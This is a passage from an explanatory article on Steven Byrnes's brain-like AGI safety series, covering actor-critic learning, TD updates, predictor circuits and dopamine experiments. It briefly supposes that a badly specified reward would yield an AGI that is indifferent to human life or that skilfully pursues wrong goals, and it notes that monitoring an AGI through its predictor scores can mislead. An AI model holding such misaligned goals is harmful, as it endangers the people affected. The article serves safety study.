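# Brain-like AGI: designs built on predictive learning and temporal-difference signals, and how safe they would be

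## What brain-like AGI means and the terms it needs

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn and make decisions on the same principles as the human brain, whatever hardware it ran on. AGI here means software that can do by itself what people, and whole societies, can do by thinking, such as developing a new science or founding a company and running it for years without anyone stepping in. The most detailed account of how brain-like AGI might work, and how it might go wrong, is *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts that Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, first published in 2022 and has revised since. His model of the brain is a hypothesis. Some neuroscientists would probably accept most of it, others would reject its central claim, and Byrnes says most have never considered the question it addresses.

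In outline, the design consists of a large learned model of the world, learned predictors that judge things such as how well a plan will turn out, and a small hand-coded part that supplies the reward from which the rest learns.

### What counts as brain-like

A brain-like AGI would share only the methods by which a brain learns and decides, and would start with no memories. A brain emulation would instead copy one particular brain, connection by connection, including that person's memories and habits. Building a brain-like AGI would therefore take less scientific work. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022), Byrnes compared understanding the brain well enough to build such a system with knowing how to train an image-recognition network. Many programmers can train one. Explaining what each of the millions of numbers in the trained network contributes is much harder,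 but a builder doesn't need to, because the training procedure finds those numbers without human help. An adult brain likewise holds decades of learned material that nobody would need to decode to write a program that learns as the brain does. Some of the anatomy may also be unnecessary, since people have lived independently and held jobs without a cerebellum.

Brain-like AGI does not require "neuromorphic" chips, which are processors whose circuits imitate neurons. It could run on ordinary processors in a data centre. Neuromorphic chips could also run software that is not brain-like AGI, such as an image classifier that has no goals.

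The ordinary artificial neural network causes more confusion because of its name. A neural network is a component made of adjustable numbers that turn inputs into outputs, and engineers can use it for almost anything. Whether a design is brain-like depends on which parts learn, what signals train them, and where the goals come from. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to differ from every known algorithm but to share its safety-relevant features with a family called actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, explained below. He excludes large language models, the networks behind chatbots, because, he argues, they get most of their ability from imitating human text. The subject is therefore a contingency plan in case language models are not enough for general intelligence. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher broadly sympathetic to Byrnes, writes in the magazine Asterisk that if they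 do turn out to be enough, Byrnes's model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety.

A brain-like AGI need not be human-like in character, since two systems can share a learning method and have entirely different motives. In *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised 2026), the third post of the series, Byrnes argues that we should expect brain-like AGIs to have radically non-human motives by default, because a programmer could build in a drive to increase a company's bank balance as easily as anything resembling kindness, and probably more easily.

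### The design task

A brain-like AGI will have a place in its source code for a reward function, the built-in rule that scores how well things are going. Byrnes, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), calls this place the "reward function slot" and stresses that programmers can fill it with whatever they want. Evolution filled the human equivalent with rules to the effect that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good. Byrnes holds that even the desires for compassion and justice grow, directly or indirectly, out of such rules. He expects the wrong code to produce an AGI that is callously indifferent to whether people live or die. Nobody knows what the right code would be, or what training environment and other choices should go with it.

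### Reward, value, actor and critic

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The learner acts, receives a number as its reward, and has to work out which of its actions made that number high, because no teacher supplies the correct action. The main difficulty is that the reward often comes long after the action that earned it.

Suppose a rat is in a maze where a corridor leads to a junction, with a piece of cheese beyond it. The reward function returns 10 when the rat eats the cheese and 0 otherwise. The corridor yields no reward, but it is a good place to be because cheese tends to follow. The *value* of a situation is the total reward the learner can expect from there onward, and the value function is the learned estimate of it. The reward function supplies the reward, but the learner has to estimate value and can get it wrong. The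 learner still bases its decisions on value, because immediate reward alone would give it no reason to enter the corridor.

In an actor-critic system, the *actor* selects actions, and the *critic* is the value function, which estimates how promising things look before and after an action. If they look better afterwards than the critic had estimated, the system becomes more likely to repeat the action in that situation, and if they look worse, it becomes less likely to. The critic simultaneously uses the same discrepancy to correct its own estimate. In Byrnes's version, the critic outputs many estimates in parallel, and overall value is only one of them.

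A "model-based" learner uses a model of its surroundings to predict the consequences of several actions. The critic scores each predicted result, and the learner carries out the action with the best score. Without a model, a learner has to try an action to discover what it leads to. A rat that has learned the layout of its maze, for example, can take a detour it has never walked before when it finds a door shut. Planning makes such systems capable, but it also means they can skillfully pursue the wrong outcomes if the value function is mistaken.

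None of the machinery contains a goal until someone supplies a reward function. Byrnes illustrates this with MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that learns its own model of each game and uses it to plan. He points out that if its programmers set the reward to zero for every outcome, MuZero would keep making random moves forever and would not develop a goal of its own, such as promoting justice.

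### Predictive learning

Brain-like designs learn their model of the world mainly through predictive learning, which means guessing the next input and correcting the guess when the input arrives. For example, when someone picks up a nearly empty milk carton that they believe is full, their arm flies upward because their brain predicted a heavier carton and prepared the muscles for it. The brain senses the actual weight a fraction of a second later and learns from the mismatch, without anyone having to tell it that the carton was nearly empty.

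Predictive learning scales so well because raw experience needs no labels. Each moment serves as the answer to the guess made just before it. Language models learn in the same way when they predict the next word of a text. *Predictive learning*, a chapter of an online textbook of computational neuroscience, contrasts this method with the older practice of training image-recognition networks on pictures that people had labelled by hand, where the work of labelling limited the supply of data. The chapter suggests that infants who cannot yet crawl do a great deal of this kind of learning while they appear only to stare. The method works only where the world has some regularity to find, so a learner watching pure noise would never improve.

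Predictive learning alone gives a system knowledge but no preferences. A perfect model of the maze includes the facts that turning left leads to cheese and turning right leads to an electric shock, but nothing in the model makes one outcome better than the other. Byrnes connects this with the philosopher David Hume's point that no set of statements about what *is* the case yields a conclusion about what *ought* to be. Not every philosopher accepts Hume's point, but in practice it is hard for a designer to avoid the conclusion that the ranking of outcomes has to come from outside the world model.

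### The temporal-difference rule

The next input arrives immediately, but the reward the critic must learn to predict may come much later. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the standard way to handle this delay. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) explains it with a weather forecaster who tries each day to predict whether it will rain on Saturday. The forecaster gives a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. The conventional method waits until Saturday, then compares every forecast with what happened. A TD method updates on Tuesday, raising the estimate for days like Monday because the later forecast is based on more information.

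For a learner that collects reward along the way, the rule has two lines:

error = r + g × V(next) − V(now)

V(now) increases by a × error

V(now) is the critic's estimate of the value of the present situation, and V(next) is its estimate for one step later. The reward received during that step is r. The discount factor g, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The learning rate a, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Textbooks usually write g and a as the Greek letters gamma and alpha. The error, called the *reward prediction error*, is what the learner received plus what it now expects, minus what it expected before.

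The rat starts in the corridor, with V(corridor) = 4, V(junction) = 6, g = 0.9 and a = 0.1. It walks to the junction and receives no reward on the way, so r = 0.

error = 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4

V(corridor) becomes 4 + 0.1 × 1.4 = 4.14

The corridor has gained value although the rat has not yet eaten anything. When the rat goes on and finds the cheese, the run ends, so V(next) is 0 and the error is 10 + 0 − 6 = 4, which raises V(junction) to 6.4. On the next run, that higher value raises the corridor's value again, to about 4.30. Value thus spreads backward one step at a time from the cheese to the events that lead up to it. If the rat keeps taking the same route, the junction's value settles at 10 and the corridor's at 9, and every error falls to zero. The cheese is still worth 10, but because it is fully expected, it no longer changes the values. If the experimenter then removes the cheese,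 the error at the end of the run is 0 + 0 − 10 = −10.

Early in training, learning one estimate from another means learning from a figure that is itself wrong: the first update pulled the corridor towards 5.4 when its true value was 9. Sutton's reply starts from the fact that a long-range error is always the sum of the short-range ones, so a learner can process it one step at a time. Suppose the forecast chance of rain on Saturday runs 50, 75, 60, 80 and 90 per cent from Monday to Friday, and then it rains, which counts as 100. The day-to-day changes are +25, −15, +20, +10 and +10, which add up to 50, the amount by which Monday's forecast fell short. For predictions that are weighted sums of their inputs, Sutton proved that one version of TD learning, which passes each change back equally to all the earlier forecasts, makes the same total corrections over each sequence as the standard method.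 It can use a fraction of the memory because it need not store each forecast until the outcome is known.

The two-line rule is at the other end of the same family. It corrects only the most recent estimate, and it reaches different answers from the conventional method when data are limited. Sutton argued that these answers are usually better because the rule uses the order in which events unfold, and he proved that the estimates converge in special cases. The proofs cover only part of what a brain-like AGI would do. They show that a critic can learn to predict reward correctly, but not whether the reward was worth predicting.

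### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether their parts learn from scratch. A part learns from scratch if its outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026), the second post of the series, compares such a part to a neural network that starts from random numbers and to a blank flash drive, neither of which can produce anything useful until it has been trained or written to. Byrnes estimates that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, mainly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and he calls this the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which works from birth. Whether the brain really divides this way is a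 disputed empirical question.

The Learning Subsystem comes to contain concepts such as debt. No one is born with this concept, some people never acquire it, and genes could not have specified in advance which neurons would encode it. The response to pain belongs to the Steering Subsystem. A newborn finds a burn unpleasant without having to learn to, and in Byrnes's account the same built-in circuitry sends the Learning Subsystem a negative reward, so a child who touches a hot stove avoids it afterwards.

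A learning algorithm that passes the test still needs a good deal of built-in structure, including rules for changing connections, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns. In Byrnes's picture, all of that is innate and only the learned content is missing at the start, so the mind does not begin as a blank slate. He also distinguishes learning from scratch from the looser idea of brain plasticity. For example, researchers have found a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won. Experience durably changes something in that circuit, but Byrnes likens it to a counter in a computer program, which could not learn a concept such as debt.

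Byrnes extends the comparison with software by likening the genome to a programmer's source code. Commercial programs are full of instructions for specific cases, such as "if the customer is in California, attach this tax form". In his view, genomes must encode similar instructions, such as raising goosebumps when cold or contracting certain muscles in a certain order to vomit. The genome also specifies the learning algorithms and the reward signals that train them. Byrnes argues that people learn to seek status and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their reward signals differ, although their cortexes run roughly similar algorithms. In much the same way, one game-learning program can become good at chess or at Go, depending on which game its programmers reward it for winning.

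| | In the brain | In a brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The genome | Code written by programmers |
| Learning Subsystem | Mainly cortex, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum | Learning algorithms, plus whatever they have learned so far |
| Steering Subsystem | Mainly hypothalamus and brainstem | Mainly hand-written code, including the reward function |

The division also makes the reward function hard to write. A designer might want to reward the system for trying to cure Alzheimer's disease or for acting ethically, but the Steering Subsystem cannot refer directly to these concepts because they are learned. Early in training they do not exist, and later they are somewhere in an enormous store of unlabelled data that no programmer wrote. The same problem arises in evolution. A gene that made people want many descendants would have to point to the neurons that represent "descendants",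 and nobody can know in advance which neurons those will be. Yet people do come to care about money, reputation and other things that no genome could specify, so some indirect route must connect built-in reward to learned concepts. Much of Byrnes's theory is an attempt to explain that route.

### Where the idea came from

Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used the TD rule before it had that name, adjusting its evaluation of each position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next. Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson built the method into a learning system with a critic in 1983. In 1988, Sutton isolated the method and gave it its first formal theory. Neuroscientists linked it to the brain in the 1990s, when they noticed that the firing of some dopamine neurons closely resembles a reward prediction error.

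By Marblestone's account, brain-inspired AI peaked around 2013, when a DeepMind program learned to play Atari video games. It had lost favour by about 2020, as researchers came to believe that simple methods with enormous amounts of data and computing power work better than careful borrowing from biology. Sutton named this the "bitter lesson" in 2019. In 2016, Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording had proposed that evolution equipped the brain with many specific cost functions, each training some part of the cortex. A cost function is a score that a system learns to minimize, in effect a reward with the sign reversed. Marblestone still thinks that AI research has largely mastered network designs and learning rules but has neglected the question of which training signals to use.

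In his series, Byrnes places the source of the training signals mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, then considers what this would mean for the safety of a machine built the same way. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details". Yann LeCun's proposals for AGI, among others, overlap with it in broad outline.

Someone choosing such a system's motives, or judging another designer's choice, can work in an order where each step builds on the last. They can start with the predictors, from those that predict a fraction of a second ahead to those that evaluate a whole plan, and then compare this machinery with what neuroscientists know of the brain. Next they can study how goals and plans form once the machinery is running, since a reward function acts only through them. They need that understanding before they can sensibly write the reward, check which goals the system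 has actually learned, and consider the alternatives of borrowing from human social drives or setting learned values directly. They can then judge other published designs and decide how much a trial run can prove.

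## Building the predictors, from a fraction of a second to a whole plan

Byrnes builds the critic, and much else in his design, from one small circuit called the short-term predictor, which learns to output a signal a fraction of a second before that signal arrives. If a designer feeds the circuit's output back to it as a training target, it can learn to predict a meal ten minutes away or estimate how well a plan will turn out.

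### The short-term predictor

Suppose a golfer repeatedly hears someone shout "Fore!" and gets hit in the face by a ball half a second later. After a few blows, the golfer starts to flinch involuntarily at the shout. The circuit that learns this has three connections to the rest of the system. *Context* signals carry anything that might help predict the blow, such as sounds, sights and learned concepts like "I am playing golf". The *output* triggers the flinch. The *supervisory signal* arrives afterwards and indicates what the output should have been. In this case, the blow triggers that signal, and the output should have been a flinch.

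To learn from an answer that comes late, the circuit keeps a brief record of which context signals were active and what it output at the time. Byrnes uses 0.3 seconds as an example of the delay:

error = supervisory signal now − output 0.3 seconds ago

The circuit strengthens the connections from the context signals that were active 0.3 seconds ago if the earlier output was too low, and weakens them if it was too high. The output comes early next time because the correction applies to the earlier context.

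Nobody has to pick out the useful context signals beforehand. If birds were singing before the first blow, the connections from the birdsong and the shout both grow stronger. When the birds later sing and no ball comes, the output is too high and the birdsong connection weakens. The shout's connection stays strong because blows keep following shouts.

A programmer could instead write a flinching rule by hand, such as flinching whenever a shape in view grows rapidly. That rule would work from the first day, whereas the learner has to be hit a few times first. But a programmer can't write a rule in advance for the low ceiling of a cave the animal discovered last week, or one that refers to a learned concept such as "playing golf". Byrnes points out that a design can include both hand-written rules and a learned predictor.

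The supervisory signal also makes learning much faster than reward would, because it contains the response the learner should have given. Such a signal isn't always available. For example, a mathematician whose proof has failed can't look up the correct next step. But Byrnes expects that evolution used supervisory signals wherever it could, and it would make sense for programmers to do the same.

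The designer can also make a predictor cautious by having a missed blow change the connections more than a false alarm does. This makes sense because a needless flinch does little harm, while failing to flinch can lead to injury. Suppose a certain sound precedes a blow one time in ten, and a full flinch is 1. With equal corrections, the output after that sound settles at 0.1. If the correction for a missed blow is nine times as strong, the output settles at 0.5. Several predictors with different ratios between the two corrections can together represent roughly how likely each outcome is, whereas a single predictor would give only an average.

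### Closing the loop

An animal digests its food sooner if it starts making digestive enzymes before the meal, but 0.3 seconds' notice doesn't help much. Byrnes's long-term predictor gives earlier notice by using the same circuit with a different source for the supervisory signal. He uses enzymes only as a toy example and says he knows nothing about how the body really controls them.

The predictor's output is a rate of enzyme production, and it goes to a two-way switch. Built-in rules, which in an AGI would be hand-written code, control the switch. Most of the time it is in *defer* mode. The body then makes enzymes at whatever rate the predictor outputs, and the same number returns to the predictor as its supervisory signal. In *override* mode the rules ignore the predictor and supply a number of their own, which both sets the rate of production and trains the predictor. The toy circuit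 has two rules for overriding:

- If the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, override with a high rate.
- If production has gone on for a long time and no food has come, override with a rate of zero.

Simple code can check both conditions, because it only has to detect a mistake after it happens. The code needs no concept of a restaurant, which the predictor can learn because its context signals include the animal's thoughts and plans.

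When the switch is set to override, the predictor learns to output the override's value just before the override arrives. When the switch is set to defer, the predictor learns to keep its output steady, following the TD rule without a reward term. If the output jumps from 2 to 7 as the context changes, 7 becomes the target for the earlier context, and next time the predictor will output something nearer 7 there. The correction runs only backward in time, so an outdated guess never becomes the target for a new one.

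Together, the two kinds of training push the output toward the value of the next override, however far off it is. When the next override is uncertain, the output approaches the average of the possible values, weighted by their likelihood. If an override of 10 is a hundred times as likely as an override of 0, the output settles at about 9.9, and the body releases the last of the enzymes only once food is in the mouth.

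In Byrnes's account, such a circuit can learn to respond minutes before an override because the predictor computes its output from the context. Several readers of his series have been puzzled by this, since the circuit seems to predict only 0.3 seconds ahead. Suppose a worm digs in the seabed for five minutes while nothing around it changes, until an override arrives and shows that the output was too low. The context was the same throughout, so the predictor cannot raise its output for the last 0.3 seconds of digging without raising it for the whole five minutes. The next time the worm digs, its enzymes start at once.

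While the worm was digging in defer mode, the loop was comparing the predictor's output with itself, so it produced no error, whatever the output was. Only overrides can move a steady but wrong output towards the right level. How long the rules stay in defer mode also limits how far ahead the predictor can predict. If the rules regularly defer for ten minutes, it can learn to predict events ten minutes away, and if they never defer, it remains a short-term predictor.

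Byrnes thinks a story by the psychiatrist David Burns may show the circuit at work in a person. As a schoolboy afraid of heights, Burns stood at the top of a 12-foot ladder because a teacher had told him to wait there until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then the fear suddenly vanished, and afterwards he enjoyed working on ladders. In Byrnes's reading, the context stayed constant, so the fear predictors kept producing the same high output and the built-in rules kept deferring to them, until one of those rules overrode the fear because nothing was happening. That override retrained the predictors. The story fits the circuit well, but it is a single anecdote that Byrnes chose because it fits.

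### From the idea to the sweater

One of the long-term predictors serves as the design's critic. It predicts valence, the signal for whether the present thought is good or bad overall. Byrnes gives the example of someone who is cold, thinks of a cosy sweater, and spends thirty seconds going upstairs to put it on. Once the sweater is on, its warmth and softness trigger an override with positive valence. Until then, according to Byrnes, the switch is in defer mode, so the predictor's guess serves as the actual valence. Because that guess is positive, the person keeps climbing even though nothing pleasant has happened yet.

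The predictor has to learn to make that positive guess before the sweater is on, and how quickly it learns this depends on what the context contains. In an example with invented numbers, a trip has three stages: the idea, the stairs, and the sweater on. The override is worth 10, the learning rate is 0.5, and every guess starts at 0.

Suppose first that the idea and the stairs are contexts with nothing in common. On the first trip, the guess at the idea moves toward the guess on the stairs, which is still 0, so it doesn't change. The guess on the stairs moves halfway to 10 and becomes 5. On the second trip, the guess at the idea moves halfway from 0 to 5 and becomes 2.5. On the third, it moves halfway from 2.5 to 7.5 and becomes 5.

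Now suppose that one concept, "getting my sweater", stays active from when the idea comes up until the sweater is on, and that the predictor bases its guess on this concept. The guess is then the same when the idea comes up as it is on the stairs, and each override changes the guess at both points.

| After trip | Separate contexts: guess at the idea | Separate contexts: guess on the stairs | One concept throughout: guess at both |
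|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.75 | 8.75 |

With only two stages before the reward, the difference is small. But a thirty-second climb divided into 0.3-second steps has 100 separate contexts, so the guess at the idea stage would stay at 0 for 99 trips and not reach 5 until the 199th. With one concept throughout, it would still reach 5 on the first trip.

A familiar complaint about TD learning is that value moves back from the reward by only one time step per attempt. People plan holidays a month ahead, which is roughly ten million steps of 0.3 seconds, but they don't need ten million holidays to learn how. Byrnes replies that a concept like "getting my sweater" can stay active over a stretch of time, so value doesn't have to move back through every step. Machine learning researchers would call such a concept a temporally extended latent variable, where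 "latent" means that the system infers it rather than senses it. The concept also lets the critic score a whole plan before the person acts, because it is already active when the plan is only an idea.

Suppose that on the fourth trip the sweater is full of moth powder and the override is −10. With one concept throughout, the guess responds just as fast to this bad outcome, falling from 8.75 to about −0.6, and the idea has lost its appeal the next time it comes up. With separate contexts, the guess when the idea comes up rises on that trip, from 5 to about 6.9, because it moves toward the guess on the stairs, which is still high before the sweater is on.

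The shortcut works only if predictive learning has already given the world model a suitable concept. A system early in training, with few concepts that last longer than a moment, would still have to learn one step at a time. Real contexts would also mix lasting signals with momentary ones, so learning speeds would fall somewhere between the two columns. If several lasting concepts are active when the override comes, "being upstairs" might get some of the credit that belongs to the sweater. Such errors matter a good deal once these concepts become the system's goals.

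### A sum of rewards or the next override

The designer also has to decide what the critic's number should stand for. In textbooks it stands for the expected sum of all future rewards, which is what the TD rule estimates in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a set of study notes on the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto. Byrnes's circuit has a switch where the textbook has a plus sign:

Summation target = r + g × V(next)

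Switch target = the override's value if there is an override, otherwise V(next)

Suppose a stubbed toe gives a reward of −1 per second, and the pain lasts 20 seconds one time and 40 the next. Without discounting, a summing critic learns a value of −20 for the first and −40 for the second. Under the switch, an override of −1 replaces the critic's guess during each second of pain, and the guess made just before the pain is trained toward the first override. The critic therefore learns a value of about −1 in both cases.

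Byrnes thinks people are closer to the switch. He doesn't regard a toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20, and five minutes later he wouldn't remember which was which. A related finding in psychology is the peak-end rule, which says that people tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Discounting would also narrow the gap under summation. A discount factor of 0.9 per second would shrink the two totals to about −8.8 and −9.9, but it would also cut the weight of anything a minute away to about 0.2%, leaving a critic of little use for planning a trip to the shops.

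Neither observation rules out summation, as Byrnes concedes. If the reward function can depend on the critic's own estimate, either version can reproduce the other's behavior. With g = 1, a summing critic behaves like the switch if its reward is zero in defer mode and equals the override minus V(next) in override mode, where V(next) cancels out. A switch that overrides at every step with r + g × V(next) is a summing critic. So the toe example shows at most which description of human value is simpler.

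The usual argument for summation is that a planner has to count rewards beyond the next one. Byrnes imagines that anyone who eats a certain tasty jelly bean will have an arm bitten off by a monster tomorrow. The next override after eating is the pleasant taste, so a critic that has learned to predict only the next override would seem to rate eating the bean as good. Byrnes replies that a person refuses the bean because they think ahead to tomorrow, and the thought of the monster makes the whole plan seem bad.

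That reply depends heavily on the thought occurring. Under the switch, a bad outcome that comes after the next override counts only if the system thinks of it, whereas a summing critic could have learned to give jelly beans a lower value even when the system doesn't think of the monster. An AGI designer also has less reason than a neuroscientist to copy people here. Most designers would want a plan that hurts somebody for twice as long to count as worse. But a running total also gives a system a reason to keep collecting small rewards for as long as it can, which the designer may not want either.

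The choice between summation and a switch sometimes makes no difference. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo received one reward per game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, after the last move. Without discounting, the sum of future rewards therefore equals the next override. In the summation version, every earlier move has a reward of 0, while in the switch version it has no reward at all. A programmer who confused the two and entered 0 as an override would train the critic to assign a value of 0 to every position before the end.

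Byrnes suspects that the brain's real rule is much closer to the switch, though it matches neither version exactly. He thinks the difference matters little to his larger argument. The difference matters more to an engineer, because the same reward function can produce different preferences depending on which target the critic learns.

### Predictors for things other than reward

The signal the loop predicts doesn't have to be a reward. In Sutton's example, a weather forecaster predicts rain, and Saturday's weather is the override.

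Byrnes therefore proposes dozens to hundreds of long-term predictors, perhaps more, working in parallel. One predicts whether the body will release cortisol, a stress hormone, and others predict eating, goosebumps or pain in an arm. He calls the whole set, including the valence predictor, the Thought Assessors. Each predictor learns how to arrive at its score, but the list of signals is built in, so nobody has a predictor for debt, for example.

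The Steering Subsystem relies on the predictors' scores, which are meaningless at first, but the predictors can still get started because built-in code corrects them. Byrnes compares a predictor to a teaching assistant who begins by handing out marks at random, and the built-in code to a professor who corrects the worst of them. The code works from the beginning because judging in hindsight is easy. When an animal gets an electric shock, for example, simple circuitry can register that the animal should have been freezing a moment ago.

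The array lets hand-written code respond to thoughts it can't interpret. A thought about dinner at a friend's house is a large pattern of activity that no programmer could have anticipated, but its scores for eating, pain and cortisol are a short list of numbers in fixed positions. The code can combine these scores with the current state of the body, so its response to the same thought can change when that state changes, without any new learning.

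In *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment* (2024), Byrnes discusses rats that went after salt water when they were short of salt, although they had never tasted it in that state. A separate salt predictor can produce this behaviour, but a critic with a single stored value for salt water could not easily do so, because all its training came from times when the rats had enough salt. To use invented numbers, a cue might make the predictor output 8 for "salt is coming". Built-in code multiplies this by −1 when the body has plenty of salt and by +1 when it is short of salt. The valence of the cue then goes from −8 to +8 as soon as the body runs short of salt.

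In the same post, Byrnes describes an experiment that seems to contradict the explanation for salt. Thirsty rats behaved as if they did not know that sugar water is especially satisfying when they are thirsty, unless they had drunk it while thirsty before. If the explanation for salt applied directly to sugar water, they should have known. So an array of predictors makes instant revaluation possible but does not guarantee it. A designer who wanted it would have to work out when the built-in code acts on a score and when the critic's stored guess takes precedence.

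Predictors can also help cause the overrides that train other predictors. For example, Byrnes argues that built-in circuitry produces laughter from a certain mix of signals for arousal and calm, and that laughing triggers a positive valence override. Someone lying alone in bed can set this off by remembering a joke. The override still trains the critic, even though nothing happened in the outside world. An engineer used to rewards that come from outside, such as points in an Atari game, would have to get used to a reward that depends partly on what the system is thinking.

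### Pausing the learning

The circuit described so far would learn some wrong lessons. Byrnes imagines doing maths homework and wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation. A fifth of a second later, an alarm rings and he has to leave for an appointment. The plain TD rule would treat the valence of the appointment as evidence about the idea of taking the square root. If the guessed valence of that idea was 6, the appointment's valence is −2 and the learning rate is 0.5, the guess falls to 2, although nothing has shown that taking the square root is a bad idea.

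His remedy is to set the learning rate to zero for that moment, so that the valence can change without altering the earlier guess. He calls this TD learning with "sporadic power outages". It would explain how people can leave a half-finished plan, do something unrelated, and come back to find the plan as attractive as before. The natural trigger for this pause in learning would be a reflex like the one that turns attention to a sudden noise.

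The hard part for a designer is deciding which changes of thought count as interruptions. An alarm clock has no bearing on the square root. But if the system is halfway through a plan and suddenly realizes that the plan would injure someone, the critic should learn from the drop in valence. If learning paused too easily, the critic wouldn't learn from thoughts that should count against a bad plan.

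### Whether the loop would work

Byrnes has worked through the circuit in his head but has not simulated it. He is optimistic that his description is broadly right, or could be made right with suitable settings and small changes. The description is simplified, and many details remain open. For instance, it leaves out time discounting, and he expects a realistic version of the switch to blend the predictor's output with the override in varying proportions.

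A reader of the series suggested that the loop might oscillate, which a simulation could examine. A predictor that looks 0.3 seconds ahead could output a wave that repeats every 0.3 seconds. Each output would then match the one 0.3 seconds later, and the loop would register no error. Byrnes agrees that the error would be zero but doubts that the predictor would ever get into such a state, because a fixed calculation on an unchanging context gives an unchanging answer. He also expects the connections to change too slowly to drive a rapid swing. The reader replied that slow changes would be hard to reconcile with learning from rare and brief overrides. They did not settle the question, and the answer may well depend on details that the toy circuit leaves out.

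Another objection concerns the word "predictor", which suggests forecasting an independent event, such as rain. The enzyme circuit's output affects which override comes next, since too many enzymes trigger the override to stop and too few trigger the override to start. Byrnes answers with an example in which training brings the output to the average of the overrides that it helps cause. Each override in the example is either 0 or 10. At an output of 2, 90% of the overrides are 0, so they average 1 and training lowers the output. At 1.8, 85% are 0 and the average is 1.5, so the output falls further. At 1.7, 83% are 0 and the average is 1.7, so the output stops changing.

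He grants that "prediction" may be a slightly dubious name for this. An engineer monitoring an AGI by reading its predictors could not treat every score as an impartial forecast, because some of the scores partly cause what they predict. The overrides need a basis outside the loop, because if the rules always supplied the predictor's current output, any output would confirm itself and the circuit would keep its random starting value.

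I know of no published simulation of the complete loop, though one may exist. The nearest thing is aintelope, a volunteer project that set out to build agents with instincts along the lines Byrnes describes. *Brain-like AGI project aintelope*, its 2022 announcement, proposed to show that a fairly simple set of instincts can shape complex behaviour in a single agent, and to test whether agents with instincts need much less training than agents without them. The founders then planned to study whether a few instincts could produce cooperative behaviour in groups of agents.

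The *aintelope project update* reports that by early 2024 the team had a simulated savanna, agents with several instincts, and funding from the Foresight Institute for two members. The team had also run experiments on fast learning, but the update gives no results from them and describes nothing like the override switch. A direct test of Byrnes's circuit could be much smaller. A few dozen simulated context signals and one predictor with its switch would be enough to find out whether the output settles and how many overrides it takes.

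## Checking the design against what is known of the brain

The best reason to expect Byrnes's circuit to work is that evolution may already have produced something like it in the brain. This argument depends on three claims: that dopamine neurons carry a TD error, that the cortex learns from scratch while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply built-in drives, and that the striatum and amygdala hold a bank of predictors, each with its own training signal. Neuroscientists have tested the dopamine claim the most, and some now reject it. The bank of predictors has the least direct evidence, though an experiment with very salty water counts against the simplest alternative.

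### Dopamine and the temporal-difference error

In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory at the University of Fribourg recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys to study movement and Parkinson's disease. According to Agüera y Arcas's *What Is Intelligence?*, two postdoctoral researchers, Peter Dayan and Read Montague, saw the recordings and recognized the error signal of TD learning in them. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes how the recordings match that signal.

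In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a small light came on, and then got a drop of fruit juice. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, the burst came with the light instead, and the juice no longer changed the firing. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fell below their resting rate at the moment when the juice was due. No outside signal marked that moment, which came more than a second after the light, so the dip must have reflected an expectation.

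The TD rule gives the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 10 and there is no discounting, so that the error is r + V(next) − V(now):

| Moment | Error | Recorded firing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, juice arrives | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | Burst |
| After training, light comes on | 0 + 10 − 0 = 10 | Burst |
| After training, juice arrives | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 | No change |
| After training, no juice comes | 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 | Dip |

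The light goes on causing a burst after training because the monkey has no way to tell when it will come on.

To time the dip correctly, the model needs a separate signal for each instant after the light, each with its own adjustable weight. Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain keeps track of a stimulus in this way. Because the task had only one reward per trial, the recordings fit Byrnes's switch as well as the textbook's running total, so a designer can't use them to choose between the two.

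*Dynamic behaviour restructuring mediates dopamine-dependent credit assignment* (2023) describes a test of whether dopamine causes learning, which recordings alone don't show. The experimenters used mice whose dopamine neurons carried a light-sensitive protein. Whenever a mouse made a movement that the experimenters had chosen, a pulse of light made those neurons fire. The mice began to make that movement more often, but control mice without the protein did not. When the experimenters paired the pulses with a different movement instead, the mice made that one more often and the old one fell back to its original rate. Pulses at random moments, at the same average rate, didn't maintain the habit. Early in training, the mice also made similar movements more often, and they only gradually narrowed down to the chosen one.

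So a burst of dopamine can reinforce whatever came just before it. The experiment doesn't show whether natural bursts signal a prediction error or reward itself, since either signal would have had the same effect.

### Learning backward from the reward

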